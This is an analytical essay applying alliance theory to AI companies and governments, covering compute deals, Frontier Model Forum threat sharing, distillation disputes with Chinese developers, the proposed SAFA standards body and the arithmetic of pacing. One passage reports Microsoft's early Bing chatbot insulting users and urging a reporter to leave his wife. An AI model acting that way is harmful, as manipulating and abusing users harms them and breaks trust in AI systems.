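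Randall Schweller replied to Walt in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat leaves out states that join a winner for a share of the gains. Italy entered World War II on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten, although Germany had not threatened to attack Italy. Schweller thought states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get more. If he is right, a developer might join the leader without fearing it.

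These theories leave out other reasons for companies to cooperate. A company may sell to a rival simply because the rival pays. Companies may also want to forestall regulation by showing governments that the industry can police itself. Balancing is the better explanation if companies give up income to work with competitors, and do so more as a common threat grows. If they mainly want to avoid regulation, they are likely to start cooperating when new laws look likely and to oppose rules stricter than their own.

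| Arrangement | What a developer gives | What it gets | What either side can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips, computing or models | Money, shares, long contracts | Computing power or customers | New orders, investment, access to models |
| Early access to cyber models | Use of a powerful model before others have it | Safer software and goodwill | Access, or cooperation in testing |
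| Sharing information about threats | Its own records of attacks and dangerous capabilities | Other companies' records | Future reports, but not those already shared |
| Joint standards | Money, staff and some freedom of action | Common rules and public trust | Funding and participation |
| Ties with a government | Promises, information, early access | Contracts, permits, protection | Cooperation on one side, favours on the other |

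### Supply ties

Few developers could build all the computing capacity they need, so they depend on chip and cloud companies, some of which are their competitors. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft was already a large shareholder in OpenAI. Google also owned part of Anthropic and supplied it with chips while selling its competing Gemini models.

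Some of these deals look like balancing. OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing contracts with other cloud companies. It also reduced its dependence on Nvidia through an October 2025 deal with AMD, a smaller chip maker. Both companies stood to gain from a weaker Nvidia. AMD offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

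Commerce explains more of the overall pattern. Google supplies Anthropic with the chips it needs to compete, which would be strange if Google mainly feared Anthropic. Google earns money from the chips and from its shares in Anthropic even if Anthropic's models win customers from Gemini, and Anthropic could otherwise buy more chips from someone else. Google also sells its technology to Apple, which reportedly pays about a billion dollars a year to use Gemini in a new version of Siri, according to Tech Brew. The wish to avoid regulation has little to do with such contracts.

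Rivalry can still end supply relationships. OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor, a coding tool, and noted in its announcement that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A product built on a single supplier's model is therefore at risk whenever that supplier starts to see its customer as a competitor.

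### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress that it has put more than $10 million into research on AI security and evaluation and has a policy against lobbying (Meserole, 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*).

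The Frontier Model Forum's most important agreement dates from March 2025, when its members promised to share certain information about the risks of frontier models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A member that receives a report may use it only for safety and security, such as to repair its own safeguards or design a better test, and not to make its product more attractive to customers.

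Because of these limits, a company that tells a rival about a new way to get around a model's safeguards suffers little commercial harm, and the next warning may come from the rival. But nothing obliges a member to report its most embarrassing discoveries. The Forum acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it gives no figures or examples that would let outsiders judge how large they were.

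Balancing explains the threat reports fairly well, because the same attackers go after several companies. It doesn't explain why the Forum began when it did. The founders announced it in the same month that they made voluntary safety promises at the White House, including one to create or join a forum for common standards. They had a clear interest in showing that the industry could act before Congress did. The Forum's advice on regulation also reflects its members' interests. It recommends that sharing information voluntarily not trigger a legal duty to report, arguing that companies would otherwise share less. That argument is reasonable, but the recommendation would also let members decide how much a regulator learns.

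### Shared cyber defence

AI that can find flaws in software gives developers another reason to work with outsiders. Meserole told Congress that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking ability. He also said attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in their operations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give selected defenders early or special access to strong models so they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

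The defenders get a tool that the public doesn't have, and the developer gets safer software, some of which it uses itself. The developer can also learn how the model performs when experts use it. If a partner misuses the model, the developer can withdraw access, which it couldn't do if it had let everyone download the model.

This arrangement balances against hackers more than against another AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI each run their own programme with security teams, so the two rivals don't need to cooperate. Developers also have a commercial motive, because a bank or software company that tests a model for months may go on to buy it. And a developer that voluntarily restricts its most dangerous model has a better argument against a law controlling when it can release one. These motives don't make the repairs less useful, but they affect whom a developer might invite. A commercial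 programme will tend to favour large customers, while Meserole expects small water, energy and health care operators with weak defences to be especially exposed.

### Distillation as a shared threat

American developers have cooperated most visibly against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters investigation, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, put together 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They could reuse these examples without querying the expensive American model again.

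Distillation is not in itself illegal, and companies commonly use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which the model's owner has not permitted. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. They object on safety grounds that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can then use those abilities if the distilled model's developer publishes it for download.

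OpenAI and Microsoft investigated DeepSeek soon after it released R1 in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic stopped Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of illicit distillation, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of the same. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The story relied on unnamed sources, and only OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, nevertheless treats the effort as a joint announcement and a case of foes becoming friends.

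Sharing records helps AI developers detect a distiller that spreads its requests across several companies. Suppose each of three companies investigates any customer that sends more than 20,000 requests a day. A distiller that wants 45,000 answers a day can send 15,000 requests to each company and stay below every limit. If the companies compare records and recognise the same network of accounts, they can see all 45,000 requests. AI developers hadn't solved this problem by April, because uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they told each other.

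### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On September 8, 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

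According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions on Chinese users through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious usage and to share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms. They also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it.

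China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A longer version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* adds that American companies abuse their market power by imposing broad geographic restrictions on users. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party, so they are good evidence of the official position but not of what the companies did.

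Musk's admission about xAI gives the charge of double standards some force. But the best-known Chinese models are free for anyone to download, so an American company that learns from them usually doesn't have to evade a ban. China's foreign ministry attributed the country's AI to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry did not address the transfer stations in any detail.

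The two governments had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. American officials warned that some collection of model outputs might be theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitment, according to the Reuters investigation in NDTV. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, which suggests that they take the risk of a crackdown seriously.

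### How much distillation explains

The American agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That evidence shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. As of April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on distillation.

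The number of tokens from American models doesn't show how much they helped the Chinese models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can teach a model a new way of reasoning. A fair test would train the same model with and without the American answers, and only the Chinese companies can do that.

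Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of those models came out after R1's first release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in August and September. DeepSeek may have used these later models for later versions, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1, which had alarmed American investors and officials. The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, although DeepSeek itself had said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

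Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to Reuters. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. But a company can distil a rival's model and also do original research, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went too far when he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

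A follower that never takes the lead can still make a race more dangerous by staying close. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If distillation cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. On this reasoning, blocking distillation could give American developers more time to be careful, if they used the time that way and China didn't become more hostile in response.

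### Why American companies joined forces

Walt's theory explains the American companies' choice of opponent better than a simple balance of power does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the leading American developers, worked together against Chinese companies whose models were somewhat weaker. If developers always opposed the strongest, some of the three might have joined the Chinese companies against another American company. The Chinese companies competed closely with the American developers by offering cheap models to the same customers. Distillation improved their ability to take those customers, and evading the rules made their intentions look hostile.

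Commercial motives would lead to almost the same behaviour. American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to Bloomberg's report in Hindustan Times. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the cooperation as a defence of pricing power and reports that Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with Chinese models. The terms of service also support a commercial explanation, since they restrict competing models whether or not those models have good safeguards. A company worried only about safeguards would not object to a careful competitor learning from its model.

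The companies' worry about security can still be sincere. Anthropic described the danger as extending beyond any one company or region, and the Forum has other reasons to track attacks on its members. But the prospect of losing sales would probably have been enough to make these companies share their records. A wish to prevent regulation explains very little here, because the companies wanted the government to do more. They asked for clearer legal guidance on sharing and reported their Chinese rivals to Congress. This was partly buck-passing, since spies and diplomats can put pressure on a foreign company in ways that OpenAI can't, and taxpayers bear the cost.

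Other American companies stayed out of the dispute or preferred the Chinese side. In July 2026 dozens of start-ups urged the Trump administration to think carefully before banning or strictly limiting foreign models, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports. These start-ups resemble Schweller's profit-seekers more than frightened states. The cheap foreign models lower their costs, and a weaker OpenAI or Anthropic would not obviously harm them.

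### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also planned a more ambitious alliance, an AI standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testing needs expensive computing power and excellent researchers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the standards body before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15.

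The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Most of the public details come from people who spoke anonymously to the news site behind The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese summary of that report by Li Jia (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*) lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before developers release a model
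- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. The group had considered well-known people from both American parties as leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. It had not yet approached everyone on its list.

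The companies modelled the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), SAFA would have no government oversight, and its planners have not said how it would enforce its standards. Unless a law required membership, a developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models.

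Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to join the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold that SAFA itself would set. Some people in the industry therefore worry that its founders could use the rules to keep competitors out. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel in the name of safety. If SAFA made the public trust AI more, though, Meta would benefit without paying for the tests, much like a state that passes the buck.

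The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early 2027. In early December it still appeared to be a plan, with no published rules on membership or penalties.

SAFA is better compared to an assurance game than to an alliance that balances against a rival. In an assurance game, a developer accepts the disadvantages of taking care if it expects its rivals to take care too. With common tests, a developer that spent a month on safety would be at less of a disadvantage if its closest competitors spent the month the same way. Balancing is a poor explanation because SAFA's standards would apply first to its own founders, and the Chinese developers would be free to ignore them. The founders might be trying to protect themselves from a dangerous technology, but Walt's theory is about threats from other actors.

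The three companies had first sought a body with federal oversight, so the record only partly fits the suspicion that they wanted to avoid regulation. According to Li, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration, which is compatible with Li's account. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

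A company that simply wanted to be left alone would not ask for federal oversight. But established companies may prefer regulation they help design, especially if they can meet its costs more easily than a newcomer can. Funding most of a regulator would also give them influence over it. The founders' motives will be clearer if Congress moves towards a stricter law and they have to choose between supporting it and citing SAFA as a reason to wait.

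The opponents also had commercial interests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Joint standards written by three competitors could put Meta at a disadvantage. Huang called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and would probably sell fewer if developers slowed down. Commercial interests don't show that either man's objection is wrong or that the founders' standards are bad.

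### Ties with governments

Meta and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on December 3, 2026, to have the promised safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month. They are also to announce by then how they will check that their models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and a board committee at each company should have met by that date to review the company's compliance.

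The accord is less demanding for Meta than SAFA might be because it lets each company carry out the commitments in its own way, which suits Zuckerberg. Signing to keep the government's goodwill looks like bandwagoning for profit, with the government as the strong actor. Fear may also be a motive, since the administration could use its powers over contracts, permits and exports against a company that refused to sign.

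The signatories may have signed to forestall regulation by Congress or the states, where they could cite the accord as evidence that new laws were unnecessary. Strict rules were less likely to come from the White House, since President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes in September. The government gains information about powerful models and some influence over how companies control them without having to pass a law, but the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides find it useful.

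Chinese developers are more closely tied to their government and less free to end the relationship. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use, though it does not tell companies to distil American models. The government wants cheap models that factories can run with limited computing power. The developers get official encouragement, and a ministry threatens countermeasures on their behalf. Commerce and industrial policy explain much of this arrangement, but American chip limits have strengthened it by making efficient models more valuable to the companies and the state.

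## How alliances strain their members and provoke rivals

An ally may desert its partner when the partner needs help, which political scientists call abandonment. It may also drag the partner into a conflict the partner wanted to avoid, which they call entrapment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that the steps a state takes to reduce one of these risks tend to increase the other.

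If a state promises firm support, its ally has little reason to look for another protector, but may take more risks because it expects rescue. If the state keeps its promise vague, the ally has to be careful, but it may also doubt the alliance and leave. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe the same choice for a state that tries to restrain its ally.

A firm promise to an ally can also deter or provoke a rival. Keeping the promise vague restrains the ally but may tempt the rival to attack. By the time Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, clearly warned Germany in July 1914 that Britain would fight, it was too late to change German plans. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented the war.

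The partner that needs the alliance less can ask for more. Before 1914 France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France strengthened that alliance by promising more. Britain was more dependent on France, so the French obtained a firmer promise from the British.

### Depending on a larger company

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues doubted that start-ups could get enough computing power to keep competing without larger partners, such as Microsoft for OpenAI or Alphabet and Amazon for Anthropic.

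OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began in 2019 and gave both companies reason to fear entrapment. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, insulted some users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the release. Microsoft was in a hurry to take customers from Google, but OpenAI's reputation was also at risk.

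In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, only shortly before the announcement. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. Microsoft's money and computing power gave it great influence in the crisis, but its own products depended on a company whose board it did not control.

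Both companies then reduced their dependence on each other. Microsoft hired most of the staff of another start-up, Inflection, and began to offer Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, while OpenAI turned to other cloud companies. In a new agreement in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's computing supplier, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. This kind of purchase commitment, which is rare in military alliances, protects Microsoft against losing its customer, but the spending would be hard to sustain if OpenAI slowed down.

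### Depending on a government

Anthropic's work for the US Defense Department shows the dilemma more plainly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the company had a contract worth up to $200 million and that Claude ran on classified networks through partners including the software company Palantir. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance of their own people, and he worried about weapons that a handful of people could control alone. Palantir also helped US immigration authorities track down migrants. The Decoder therefore warned that Anthropic's products might strengthen autocracy at home, which would be a form of entrapment.

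The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic tried to avoid entrapment by refusing to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It was abandoned on February 27, 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

The government could be firm because another supplier was ready. It still depended on Anthropic to some extent, since it gave the department six months to replace Claude. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue from other customers, so the company could afford to refuse. But an American company cannot leave its government as a state can leave an alliance, and in September Anthropic signed the White House accord along with its competitors.

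### Free-riding, chain gangs and passed bucks

Members of an alliance also disagree about who should pay. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why large NATO members tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence than small ones. The largest member has the most to lose, so it spends heavily to protect itself. That spending also protects the smaller members, which then have little reason to add to it.

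The same reasoning applies to safety research that every AI company can use. Suppose there are four possible projects, each costing $10 million:

| Project | Worth to a large company | Worth to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| First | $24 million | $8 million |
| Second | $18 million | $6 million |
| Third | $12 million | $4 million |
| Fourth | $9 million | $3 million |

The large company pays for the first three, because each is worth more to it than the cost. The small company pays for none and still gets $18 million of benefit. Neither company pays for the fourth, although it is worth $12 million to them together.

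SpaceX is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum but can read the published research that the Forum funds, so it could free-ride. However, there is no good evidence that any developer has cut its own safety research because others were paying for theirs. Much of this research is useful only to companies with staff who understand it, so a free-rider may benefit less than the table suggests.

Allies can also do too much for each other. Chain-ganging means following a reckless ally into a conflict because its defeat would be a disaster for oneself. Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 partly because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In the 1930s, Hitler's opponents did the opposite and passed the buck, each leaving the others to confront him. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime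 minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead.

Waltz's theory allows for both mistakes but does not predict which one states will make. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990; not the Glenn Snyder of the alliance dilemma) add leaders' beliefs about war to the theory. Leaders who think attack has the advantage fear that an ally could fall within weeks, so they rush to help it. Leaders who think defence has the advantage expect the ally to hold out, so they leave the fighting to it. Christensen and Snyder argue that European leaders misjudged whether attack or defence had the advantage before both world wars.

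No one has documented an AI developer being dragged into a conflict in this way. The closest parallel is Oracle's financial dependence on OpenAI. Oracle, a cloud company, agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing power and has borrowed heavily to build it. Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI could not pay, so it has a strong interest in OpenAI's growth. Buck-passing is easier to find. For example, American companies have appealed to the US government to deal with Chinese distillation. By Christensen and Snyder's reasoning, a government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive is more likely to stand by its leading company, however careless that company is.

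### A coalition of democracies and the Chinese reply

Grey knew before 1914 that Britain's growing ties with France and Russia frightened Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little about it, because he might have lost his partners if he had tried to reassure Germany. An alliance formed against a threat can therefore make the threat worse, even when its members see this happening.

The same problem arises with proposals for an alliance of democracies in AI. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules and defend each other with AI, including AI-powered drones. Amodei wanted the benefits of membership and the drawbacks of staying out to grow until, ideally, the whole world had joined. Countries that remained committed to repression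 would face a coalition able to "contain and outcompete" them.

Amodei has serious reasons for supporting the coalition's limits on chips. Anthropic has argued that authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to enforce their rule, and that AI could remove this limit. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. But if Chinese leaders believe the comparison, they have to see the chip limits as a plan to keep China at that disadvantage.

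In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Their governments would then, or at the same time, seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also wanted the democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists some of the means: no sales of advanced chips to China, and action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

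China responded within two days. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Chen Yixin, a top security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to work together.

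These replies are weak evidence that the proposal changed Chinese policy, because Beijing would probably have criticised any American plan that included export limits. They are better evidence that the two halves of Amodei's plan work against each other. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that global pacing will require cooperation with China, but the Chinese government focused mainly on the part of the essay directed against it. President Trump rejected the other part, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

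China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths that the United States needs for missiles and drones, and NDTV reports that fear of losing them has made Washington cautious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the more dangerous possibility that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that its chance to act is running out, though he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might respond to such a lead by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. China would then resemble the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles because it expects to lose if it waits.

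Amodei responds that equality between the two countries would be worse. In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he said that if they were level at every stage, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead. He wanted export controls to preserve a two-year lead for the United States, which could use part of that time to work on safeguards. The 2013 race model supports his argument if the trailing country gives up, but not if it retaliates.

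Reassuring China would strain the coalition. Japan and the Netherlands limited their exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 after American pressure, and their companies lost Chinese sales. If the United States then sells China better chips, as Trump has been willing to do, those allies may wonder why they limited their own exports.

### How much time a lead can buy

A coalition can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Communist Party will pull ahead.

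Suppose the lead is nine months, meaning that Chinese developers would need nine months at their normal speed to reach today's American level. Nine months is at the high end of current estimates. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at about six and a half months and reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put it at six to nine.

If American companies have a nine-month lead and go at half speed while China does not slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 18 months. The Americans make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they stop completely, the lead lasts nine months and they gain the same amount. Slowing down partially therefore spreads the same extra time over a longer period. A coalition that wanted to stay three months ahead could gain only six months.

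The calculation changes if the lead is already shrinking. Suppose China is now advancing a third faster than the United States, so that the lead falls by one month every three months even when nobody slows down. After a year of negotiations within the coalition, only five months of it are left. The extra time is then:

extra time = lead × (1 − s) / (c − s)

Here s is the coalition's speed while pacing and c is China's speed, both as a share of the normal American speed.

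| Situation | Extra time at half speed | Extra time with a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lead of 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Shrinking lead, pacing starts now | 5.4 months | 6.75 months |
| Shrinking lead, pacing starts in a year | 3 months | 3.75 months |

A year's delay uses up almost half of the available time. A shrinking lead also favours a short, sharp slowdown over a long, gentle one, because the coalition loses some of its lead every month no matter how it uses it.

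Both calculations assume that Chinese developers keep their speed when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, comparing Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The developers distil American models, copy methods American companies have already tested, and buy training data for less a few months after it goes on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

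The larger figure rests partly on work by IFP, an American think tank. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover half of that lead. If an American slowdown cut China's speed to three quarters of normal, a nine-month lead would give American developers 18 extra months at half speed, twice as many as if China kept its normal speed. But the evidence on distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, an American slowdown would slow China less, because Chinese developers would already be getting less help from American models.

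Even a large lead may not make the United States willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. When tests show China behind, people point to its engineers or its electricity supply. Qian replies that of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025, and that electricity can't make up for missing chips. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

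Amodei's advice to keep the lead as large as possible makes this problem more likely, because time spent on safety reduces the lead. The coalition would have to decide in advance how many months of its lead it was willing to spend on safety and who would measure them.

### Countries between the two powers

Most countries have no frontier developer. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that these countries could lose their say over AI if Washington and Beijing treat it mainly as a race. They have several ways to avoid this, each with a different mix of abandonment and entrapment risks.

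**Hedging** means keeping ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. When Huawei, the Chinese technology company, bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, Washington hurried to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV. Data centres in Southeast Asia rent American chips to Chinese companies. Free Chinese models make hedging less risky, since a country that has downloaded one can keep using it even if relations with Beijing go bad. But a great power may insist that a country or company choose a side. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei's equipment under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

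**Joining an American-led project** offers more computing power than most countries could afford alone. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and later admit others that met the coalition's standards, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs. The United States took a smaller step in December 2025 with Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains that Japan and South Korea also signed. Members of such a group might face Chinese retaliation in a quarrel they did not start. A later president could also cut off their access to American chips and models, and by then they might have no alternative.

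**Pooling markets** gives middle powers some influence over companies in both countries. Suppose a developer earns $20 million a year in each of five countries, and meeting a safety rule would cost it $50 million a year. If only one country imposed the rule, the developer would leave that market. If all five imposed it together, leaving would lose the developer $100 million a year, so it would do better to comply. The European Union's AI Act works on this principle, though it doesn't limit the pace of development.

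Middle powers could also act together without either leading power. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so and said that cooperation on AI should spare them from having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Some middle powers control technology that the leading powers need, such as Dutch machines for making advanced chips and South Korean memory. In theory they could withhold these until both powers accepted limits on AI, but no group of middle powers has tried. Several rely on the United States for their defence, and each would be tempted to let the others take the risk.

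### Players in a simulated race

Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer some evidence on how people behave when they play companies and states. They studied 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn the teams chose policies and divided their research effort without knowing what the others would do, and they could keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decided the results, partly by rolling dice.

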